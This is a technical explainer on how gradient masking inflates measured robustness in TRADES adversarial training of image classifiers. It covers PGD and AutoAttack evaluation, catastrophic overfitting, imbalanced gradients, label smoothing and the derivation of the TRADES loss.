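# How gradient masking inflates measured robustness in TRADES adversarial training, and how to detect it

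## Adversarial attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Adversarial training methods teach an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. TRADES, a widely used method introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, adds to the ordinary training loss a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions for a clean image and for a perturbed copy. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, an October 2024 preprint, Li, Liang and colleagues report that some TRADES models score well against the quick attack that researchers run during training but much worse against AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks. They attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Readers therefore need to know how an attack works and what its failure can prove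 before they can judge the robustness figure it produces.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$. It takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one number, called a logit, for each of $k$ classes. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits $z_1,\dots,z_k$ into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. The cross-entropy loss for an image whose true class is $y$ is $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows as $p_y$ shrinks. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.67, and if it is the true class, the loss is 0.41. If a change to the image moves the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the probability of the first class drops to 0.37, the loss rises to 0.99 and the prediction is wrong.

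An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it differs from a correctly classified image by no more than a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Most work on TRADES limits the change to any single pixel value (the maximum, or $\ell_\infty$, norm) and sets $\varepsilon$ to 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. People rarely notice such a change, but it can make an undefended network misclassify every image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for the robustness of image classifiers, includes one such network tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly, and 0.0% under attack at this budget.

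Szegedy and colleagues documented the phenomenon in 2013. As Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recounts, they also found that adversarial examples transfer between networks with different architectures and training sets, which made a quirk of one implementation an unlikely cause. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in 2014: networks behave almost linearly in their many inputs, so that tiny changes add up when all of them point the right way. The right way is given by the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, a list with one slope per pixel value. Their Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) moves every value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

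$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the loss were exactly linear and its slopes had an average absolute value of only 0.01, this single step would raise the loss by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. That is more than the rise that flipped the prediction in the three-class example.

FGSM is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either query the model and observe its outputs, or build adversarial examples on another model and hope they transfer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two settings on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. A seven-step white-box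 attack reduced accuracy to 50.0%. When they generated the images by running the same attack on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%, or 86.0% if the copy had been trained only on clean images. The white-box attack should be the strongest, since an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can.

### Projected gradient descent

The loss of a real network is not linear, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

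$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one. For the maximum norm this amounts to clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and then to the valid range from 0 to 1. (The name is a little misleading, because the attack climbs the loss. It descends on the negative of the loss.)

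A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, and the ten-step attack is called PGD-10. For a colour value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, this budget permits anything from 92 to 108. If the attack starts this value at 103 and the slope is positive for three steps, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the next step takes it to 106. Each step uses only the sign of the slope, so a value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

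The step size has to suit the budget and the number of steps. The permitted interval is 16 levels wide, and ten steps of two levels cover 20, so every value can reach either end from any starting point with at least two steps to spare. With steps of half a level, a value could move at most five levels from its start. With steps of 16 levels, it would jump from one end of the interval to the other each time the slope changed sign.

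PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget. The loss has many local maxima there, so the result depends on the starting point. An evaluator can therefore run the attack from several random starts and count an image as broken if any run breaks it. Durgule's evaluation, for example, uses 20 steps and three restarts. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues report 93.2% accuracy after 40 steps from one start, 90.4% with twenty restarts, and 89.3% with twenty restarts of 100 steps each.

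They also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses than PGD does, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. Much of the later trust in PGD comes from this conjecture. But the evidence for it came from networks trained with the cross-entropy loss, on either clean images or PGD examples, and may not hold for a model trained with a different loss.

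### What accuracy under attack measures

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly for every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change to 3,072 values, so evaluators run an attack $A$, which returns one perturbation $\delta_A$ per image, and count how many images survive. Write $\hat y(x)$ for the predicted class and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then for every image

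$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x+\delta)=y\big]\;\le\;\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x+\delta_A)=y\big],$$

because $\delta_A$ is one of the perturbations over which the left side takes its minimum. Averaged over the test images, the left side is robust accuracy and the right side is accuracy under the attack. The second figure is thus an upper bound on the first, whatever the attack. A weak attack, a badly tuned one or one with a programming error always errs in the model's favour.

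The bound can be loose. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. RobustBench lists their paper's entry at 44.04% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard, built with an operator called MeanSparse that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaces that operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers this to 73.10%. Another entry, which combines a network with a differential equation, drops from 71.28% to 64.20%. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper behind the leaderboard, invites outside evaluators to submit attacks of this kind, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate.

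A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation succeeds, and such proofs are available mainly for networks designed for the purpose. One such network on the leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The networks that most researchers train have no useful lower bound, so confidence in their robustness figures depends on confidence in the attack.

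### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, asks for weights that make the *worst* loss within the budget small:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Standard adversarial training (PGD-AT) approximates the inner problem with PGD. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, computes the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed images and adjusts the weights to lower it. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, supports this method. It states that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the gradient of the loss at the inner maximum gives a direction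 that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues note that these conditions do not strictly hold, since common network components are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

The program has to run the attack again for every batch because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. After an update, a perturbation computed for the old weights is still within the budget but may be far from the worst one. The network could also memorize a stored set of perturbations. Similarly, when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations FGSM produces and showed no robustness against PGD. They therefore advise training against the strongest attack that the available compute allows. They also recommend a large network,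 since small ones trained against PGD sometimes collapsed into predicting a single class for every image.

Generating new attacks for every update takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues train for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with 195 updates per epoch on batches of 256 images. With a ten-step attack before each update, that comes to 39,000 weight updates and another 390,000 gradient computations for the attacks. Restarts would multiply the attack computation. Mądry and colleagues omit them in training because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch anyway.

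### Choosing and testing a checkpoint

Longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked the test accuracy of a PGD-AT network on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which scales the weight updates, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. Their reproduction of TRADES showed a similar decline, from 55.9% to 49.4%. They call this decline robust overfitting. None of the other remedies they tried, used alone, did better than keeping an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). With an earlier checkpoint, plain PGD-AT reached 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack.

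Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test images would leak test information into the selection, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for validation and chose the checkpoint on those. For a smaller network, the chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored highest on that set.

As is now usual, Li and colleagues measure PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after every epoch, keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy and evaluate it with AutoAttack at the end. Saving AutoAttack for the end is sensible because it takes far too much computation to run after each of 200 epochs. They specify ten steps of 2/255 for the training attack but give no separate step size for the validation attack.

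The routine can keep a less robust checkpoint because it selects for PGD-10 accuracy, which the inequality above shows is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. This bound can be high because the model is robust or because PGD-10 works badly on it. For example, if one epoch has a robust accuracy of 47% and a PGD-10 accuracy of 50%, and another has 40% and 53%, the routine keeps the second. AutoAttack may show the mistake afterwards, but the better checkpoint may no longer exist by then.

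### The current standing of the field

Robustness on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably since 2017, though more slowly in recent years. The figures below come from RobustBench. The last row shows the leaderboard in April 2026, and the row above it is from late 2020. Robust accuracy here means the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced at a budget of 8/255 (or 0.031, slightly less, for TRADES).

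| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD-AT with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Best entry, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The model in the last row is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. In their September 2026 preprint *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues estimate that such a training run takes more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They still count adversarial training as one of the two dominant approaches, along with purification, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. Their own method uses neither and reaches 76.63%, but they do not consider the leaderboard figures directly comparable because their model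 is randomised and they test it with a different version of AutoAttack.

CIFAR-100, the main dataset of Li and colleagues, has a hundred classes and is much harder than CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66%, and small networks trained without extra data fall far short of that. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracies of 46.95% on CIFAR-10 and 23.78% on CIFAR-100 for PreActResNet-18, a compact 18-layer network, trained on PGD-10 examples. The leaderboard's CIFAR-100 entry from Rice and colleagues, which uses the same architecture, has a robust accuracy of 18.95%. Li and colleagues use a ResNet-18, which is similar, so an AutoAttack accuracy of around 20% on CIFAR-100 is ordinary for a model of that size and is not in itself a sign that training went wrong.

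## What gradient masking is and how training can produce it

Gradient masking is one of several reasons accuracy under PGD can exceed robust accuracy. A model masks its gradients at an image $x$ if some perturbation within the budget makes it misclassify $x$, but an attack that follows the gradient of its loss finds no such perturbation because the gradient leads elsewhere or gives no direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, draw on earlier work by Papernot and colleagues to define a defence as causing gradient masking if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples.

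Gradient attacks also fail on a truly robust model, so a failed attack is not evidence of masking. To show masking, an evaluator has to find an adversarial example another way, such as random search, transfer from another network or the gradient of a different loss. Masking also depends on the attack, so PGD with large steps can succeed on a model where PGD with small steps fails.

### Masking by design

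Athalye and colleagues reserve the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking that follows necessarily from the way someone built a defence. They distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification, the slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. To get around this, the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the prediction but replace it with a smooth approximation, often the identity function, when computing the gradient.

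Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or its input. The gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws.

Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that such a loop amounts to a single, extremely deep network. If each of 200 passes halves the gradient, it shrinks to $2^{-200}$ of its original size, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The attacker can avoid this by rewriting the problem in terms of a new variable that makes the loop unnecessary.

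Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences claiming white-box robustness at a major 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They found no obfuscation in the other two, which used adversarial training, one of them PGD-AT. An ordinary network trained with TRADES has no rounding step, no randomness at test time and no loop, so if its gradients are masked, the cause must lie in the weights that training produced. Athalye and colleagues also note that a model can learn to make its gradients point the wrong way.

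### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that an input is a single number, that the attacker may change it by any $\delta$ from −8 to 8, and that the loss on the true class is

$$L(\delta)=\begin{cases}0.28+0.02\,\delta & -8\le\delta\le 1\\ 0.35-0.05\,\delta & 1\le\delta\le 3\\ 0.6\,\delta-1.6 & 3\le\delta\le 6\\ 5.6-0.6\,\delta & 6\le\delta\le 8.\end{cases}$$

The loss has a small peak of 0.30 at $\delta=1$, a dip to 0.20 at $\delta=3$ and a much higher peak of 2.0 at $\delta=6$. With two classes, the model misclassifies the input when the loss exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, because the probability of the true class is then below one half. This happens for every permitted $\delta$ above 3.82, which is about 26% of the permitted interval.

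PGD starts at $\delta=0$ with steps of 2. The slope there is positive, so it moves to 2, where the slope is negative, so it moves back to 0. After ten steps it is at 0 again with a loss of 0.28, and a thousand steps would end no better. With much shorter steps it would settle around the crest at a loss of about 0.30. The height of the peak makes no difference, because the gradient depends only on the loss very near the current point.

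Ten uniformly random guesses, however, find a misclassified input with a probability of 95%. PGD with a single random start is less likely to succeed, because it fails from every starting point below 3, which is 69% of the interval. Ten random restarts would raise its chance of success to 98% but take ten times as much compute. With a step size of 4, PGD would succeed on its first step, which passes over the crest and the dip and lands at $\delta=4$, where the loss is 0.8.

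Random search is much weaker on an image with 3,072 values, because a random perturbation has almost no component along any particular direction. Athalye and colleagues still recommend it as a check, with $10^5$ or more samples per image, since random search should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

### Failures that resemble masking

An attack with too few steps can fail even though every gradient is correct. Suppose the loss rises evenly from $\delta=0$ to a peak at 7 and crosses the error threshold at 6. Ten steps of half a level stop at 5, short of the threshold, while twenty steps are enough to cross it. More steps or larger ones solve this problem, but more steps alone don't help an attack that keeps jumping back and forth across a peak.

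Robust overfitting, the late decline that Rice and colleagues tracked, is a real loss of robustness, and PGD accuracy falls with it. Masking instead keeps PGD accuracy high when robustness is low. Robust overfitting is also different from catastrophic overfitting, which is described below. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts the gradual decline in robust overfitting with the abrupt fall to near 0% in catastrophic overfitting.

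An attack can also raise its loss without changing the prediction, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. With three classes, the first of them correct, probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 give a cross-entropy of 1.02 and a correct prediction. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 give a lower cross-entropy, 0.80, and a wrong prediction. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the first set over the second. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where some failed attacks raised the loss as much as successful ones but spread the probability over several wrong classes.

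Xia and colleagues therefore separate the error caused by the choice of loss from the error caused by failing to find that loss's maximum, and they treat gradient masking as an extreme case of the second. Other researchers also use the term when switching to a different loss is enough to break the model. Both errors inflate the reported robustness, but they need different remedies. Restarts help when the search gets stuck, but do little when it finds the maximum of an unsuitable loss.

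### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step attacks gives the clearest case of masking that nobody designed. The trainer lowers the loss on the image $x_{\text{FGSM}}$ that a single gradient step produces. A model can achieve this by having a low loss everywhere within the budget. It can also do so with

$$L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{FGSM}}),y\big)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big),$$

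in which case harmful perturbations still exist but FGSM no longer finds them. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call this solution a degenerate minimum. It is available because the weights determine both the loss and the perturbation, so training can lower the loss by making the attack worse.

They demonstrated it on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against a single-step attack with a budget of 16/256. The network classified 73.4% of images correctly under that attack. When they used half the budget on a random step before computing the gradient, accuracy fell to 35.2%. Two gradient steps lowered it only to 41.7%, so a random first step helped the attack more than a first step based on the gradient. On an undefended network of the same design, two gradient steps lowered accuracy more than a random step followed by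 a gradient step. Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network were also more effective than the original white-box attack, cutting accuracy to 63.7%.

The trained network's loss curved sharply close to each image, much like the crest in the one-dimensional example. It was not flat there, since the network's average gradient was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the undefended network.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the phenomenon *catastrophic overfitting*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with a strong PGD attack of 50 steps and ten restarts. The plain version, which starts each step at the clean image, had 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting from a random point within the budget raised PGD accuracy to 44.01%, and also lengthening the step slightly, to 10/255, raised it to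 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, which pushes every value to the edge of the budget, PGD accuracy fell back to 0.00% despite the random start.

Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that plain FGSM training overfits to a restricted set of perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate. The random start gives only limited protection. At a budget of 16/255, the same paper reports robust accuracy of 22.24% for random-start FGSM and 30.65% for training on PGD-10. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that a random start delays the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, whereas training on two-step PGD avoids it.

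After a collapse, FGSM accuracy can even exceed clean accuracy. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) plotted accuracy against FGSM step length for a collapsed model trained with steps of 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255, so a shorter step in the training direction fooled it where a longer one did not. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting. It occurs only when the training perturbation is large and fixed in length, so they prevent it by varying the length during training.

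Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting almost batch by batch in FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Measured once per epoch, PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% between consecutive epochs. Closer tracking showed that the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell first, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones). PGD-10 accuracy dropped only afterwards, from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a few "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss falls when the attack should raise it, also appear before the collapse.

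Pan also examined why training does not undo the damage. He moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed state. Along this path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to push the weights back toward the robust state. Pan's argument for this is informal, but the measurement supports it for the setup he studied.

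After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose as high as 86%, although PGD-10 broke the model. Pan calls this textbook gradient masking. The result also shows that masking can overlap with the problem of using too few attack steps, since a few more steps were enough to escape the misleading region. Anyone who validates with PGD-10 will notice catastrophic overfitting immediately. The TRADES runs of Li and colleagues are harder to catch because PGD-10 accuracy stays high.

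### Imbalanced gradients

Long PGD runs also fail against several models trained on stronger attacks. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) trace this in *Imbalanced Gradients* to the two terms of the margin loss, $z_{\max}-z_y$, where $z_y$ is the logit of the true class and $z_{\max}$ is the largest other logit. The attacker can raise the margin by lowering $z_y$ or by raising $z_{\max}$. If the two terms require opposite changes to the input and one has a much steeper slope, the attack follows the steeper term, even if that term soon levels off.

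Their illustration has a single input value and a budget of 2. Moving right lowers the true logit at a rate of 3, and moving left raises the rival logit at a rate of 1. The combined slope is 2 to the right, so the attack moves right to +2, where the prediction is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at −2. Ma and colleagues found a similar case in a real network, where the attack could succeed only by moving in a direction that increased the logit of the true class.

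To measure the effect, they take the input values where the slopes of the two terms have opposite signs and group them by which term is steeper. Summing the absolute slopes of the margin loss in each group gives $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the gradient imbalance ratio is $\max\{r_1/r_2,\;r_2/r_1\}$. A ratio of 1 means balance. A high ratio is grounds for suspicion but does not predict the size of the overestimate, because the imbalance can disappear as the attack proceeds. One model was 11 points more robust than another despite having a higher ratio.

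For the first 20 steps, their margin decomposition attack changes only one term of the margin, either raising $z_{\max}$ or lowering $z_y$, and it alternates between the two from one restart to the next. The remaining 80 steps continue from that point and maximise the full margin. Both stages start with a step size of twice the budget and gradually reduce it, which helps the attack leave flat regions. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. PGD uses 100 steps and five restarts, so a shortage of steps is unlikely to explain the differences.

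| Training method | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.74% | 52.54% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |

The last four methods have much higher PGD accuracy than TRADES but lower AutoAttack accuracy than plain PGD-AT. The TRADES model in the table loses only 2.4 points between PGD and AutoAttack, so training with TRADES does not always lead to a large overestimate. Ma and colleagues present imbalanced gradients as a new type of gradient masking that the usual checks for obfuscated gradients miss. AutoAttack already exposes it, though, since replacing two of its four attacks with versions of margin decomposition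 lowered accuracy by at most another 0.4 points on any of the 17 models they tested.

### Label smoothing

Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training all use label smoothing. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the true class to 1. Label smoothing lowers that target and spreads the remainder over the other classes. In the common form, with ten classes and a smoothing parameter of 0.5, the target is 0.55 for the true class and 0.05 for each of the others. The equal targets encourage equal logits for the wrong classes. According to Ma and colleagues, the logits of the wrong classes then respond less to changes in the image, so the true class's logit dominates the gradient.

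They tested this by training the same network with and without label smoothing at a parameter of 0.5. For ordinary training, smoothing raised PGD accuracy from 0.00% to 10.86%, while accuracy under margin decomposition stayed at 0.00%. For PGD-AT, smoothing raised PGD accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. The apparent gain of almost six points was therefore entirely an artefact of the PGD attack. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of published defences, because those differ in many ways besides their labels.

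An earlier paper, *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019), had recommended label smoothing as a defence. It argued that smoothing narrows the gap between the gradients of different logits, so that a linear model of the network requires a larger perturbation to change the prediction. But smoothing also brings the logits closer together. If all logits shrink by a factor of ten, the gradients shrink by the same factor and the perturbation needed to change the prediction stays the same, so smaller gradients alone are not evidence of robustness.

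*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that the robustness from smoothing is incomplete, and that larger steps, restarts and different starting points break it. The same changes make the attack succeed in the one-dimensional example. The amount of smoothing also seems to matter, since *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites a finding that moderate smoothing helps adversarial training and excessive smoothing harms it. To demonstrate masking, the paper builds a masked model by combining single-step training, larger random starts and label smoothing.

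### Instance reweighting in GAIRAT

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) weights each training image in the loss by how many PGD steps the attack needs to make the model misclassify it. Images that need many steps get a small weight, and those that need few get a large one. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that this reduces robust overfitting and gives a smaller error on adversarial test images than standard adversarial training.

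Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the model's logits by 10 before the attack computed its loss. This scaling doesn't change the model's predictions, because the largest logit stays the largest. GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.76% under 20-step PGD and 43.89% under the scaled version. Too few steps can't simply explain the gap, because running PGD for 200 fine steps had barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy. For PGD-AT, scaling weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61%.

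Hitaj and colleagues explain the result by saying that scaling restores a stronger gradient. Strength alone cannot be the reason, though, because PGD uses only the sign of each slope (unless the slopes are so small that they round to zero). Scaling also changes the *direction* of the gradient, which for cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

The attack therefore pushes toward all the wrong classes at once, each in proportion to its probability. If the true class has a logit of 1.0 and the wrong classes have logits of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the class at 0.8 gets 48% of the weight among the wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to 99.5%, so the attack concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach. If this is what happens in GAIRAT, the failure is closer to the wrong-target problem that Xia and colleagues describe than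 to a search stuck behind a crest. Hitaj and colleagues call it subtle gradient masking. They did not run AutoAttack on this model, so its robust accuracy may be lower still.

### Models that are robust on some inputs and masked on others

GAIRAT kept about 44% accuracy under the scaled attack, close to what PGD-AT achieves under ordinary PGD. Masking therefore seems to have added about ten points to the measured robustness of a model that was otherwise normally robust. This partial masking is harder to recognise than the masking in a model trained on FGSM, because accuracy under a better attack still looks reasonable instead of dropping to zero.

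Masking varies from image to image even within the extreme cases. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 images that their single-step-trained network classified correctly and searched for adversarial perturbations aligned with the gradient. At budgets of 10/256 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images. For most of the others, they found at least 90 mutually perpendicular ones out of a maximum of 100. If the 80% were all robust, the network's accuracy under attack would be at least about 62%, which is 80% of its clean accuracy of 78%. An attack with a random first step reduced it to 35.2%, so many of those images must be masked, although they cannot be identified from the gradient search alone.

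Pan's results suggest that such a mixture can form because images lose robustness at different times during a collapse. Of the validation images that were robust before the collapse, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches earlier than the median image. These tended to be images for which the healthy model's correct logit was only slightly higher than the next highest. Images lost robustness in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48. A checkpoint saved partway through a collapse can therefore still be robust on confidently classified images but not on the rest.

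One of the unstable TRADES models of Li and colleagues contains all of these groups. It classifies 55.93% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy is 28.72% under PGD-10, 12.15% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 10.42% under the full AutoAttack. If these figures refer to the same images, PGD-10 breaks about 27% of them, so the gradients are still useful for attacking those images. Square Attack breaks at least another 16.6% on which PGD-10 fails, so adversarial examples exist for these images but the gradients did not lead PGD-10 to them. The other three attacks in AutoAttack break a further 1.7%. The last 10.42% may be robust, or masked in a way that defeats all four attacks.

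An evaluator can separate most of these groups by recording which images each attack breaks, not just how many. Averages over the whole test set, whether of accuracy or gradient quality, combine the groups. If gradients are masked on only 2% of images, the effect on average accuracy is no larger than the usual difference between PGD and AutoAttack on a model without gradient masking.

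## The TRADES loss and its likeness to logit pairing

If an ordinary TRADES network masks its gradients, the cause is in its weights, which depend on the training loss. The TRADES loss applies cross-entropy only to clean images and trains against an attack that doesn't use the true label, whereas PGD-AT applies cross-entropy to images from an attack that does. Li and colleagues distrust TRADES partly because they think it resembles logit pairing, a group of defences from 2018 that proved much weaker than first claimed.

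### From robust error to a training loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the model returns a single score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign. An attacker can succeed either because the model already misclassifies the clean input (natural error) or because it classifies that input correctly but its decision boundary, where $f=0$, passes within the budget (boundary error). No input belongs to both groups, so

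$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The same split works for any number of classes. The CIFAR-10 model that Zhang and colleagues released has a natural error of 15.08%. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 53.08%, so its boundary error is at least 31.84%.

Lowering either the natural error or the robust error can raise the other. In an example from the paper, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class switches after every interval of length $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but each input is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts $+1$ is wrong on half the inputs but has no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%.

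Both errors are counts that change in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise them directly. Zhang and colleagues substitute a smooth loss $\phi$ that is large when its argument is negative, such as the logistic loss $\phi(a)=\log_2(1+e^{-a})$. For natural error the argument is $f(x)y$. For boundary error they use the fact that $f(x)f(x')\le 0$ whenever a permitted input $x'$ lies on or across the boundary from $x$. The logistic loss is at least 1 for every $a\le 0$ and positive everywhere else. For any $\lambda>0$ it follows that

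$$\mathbf 1\big[\text{a boundary passes within the budget of }x\big]\;\le\;\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

Averaging this over all inputs bounds the boundary error. Combined with an older result on natural error, it gives their main theorem:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal R^*_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal R_\phi(f)-\mathcal R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb E\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big).$$

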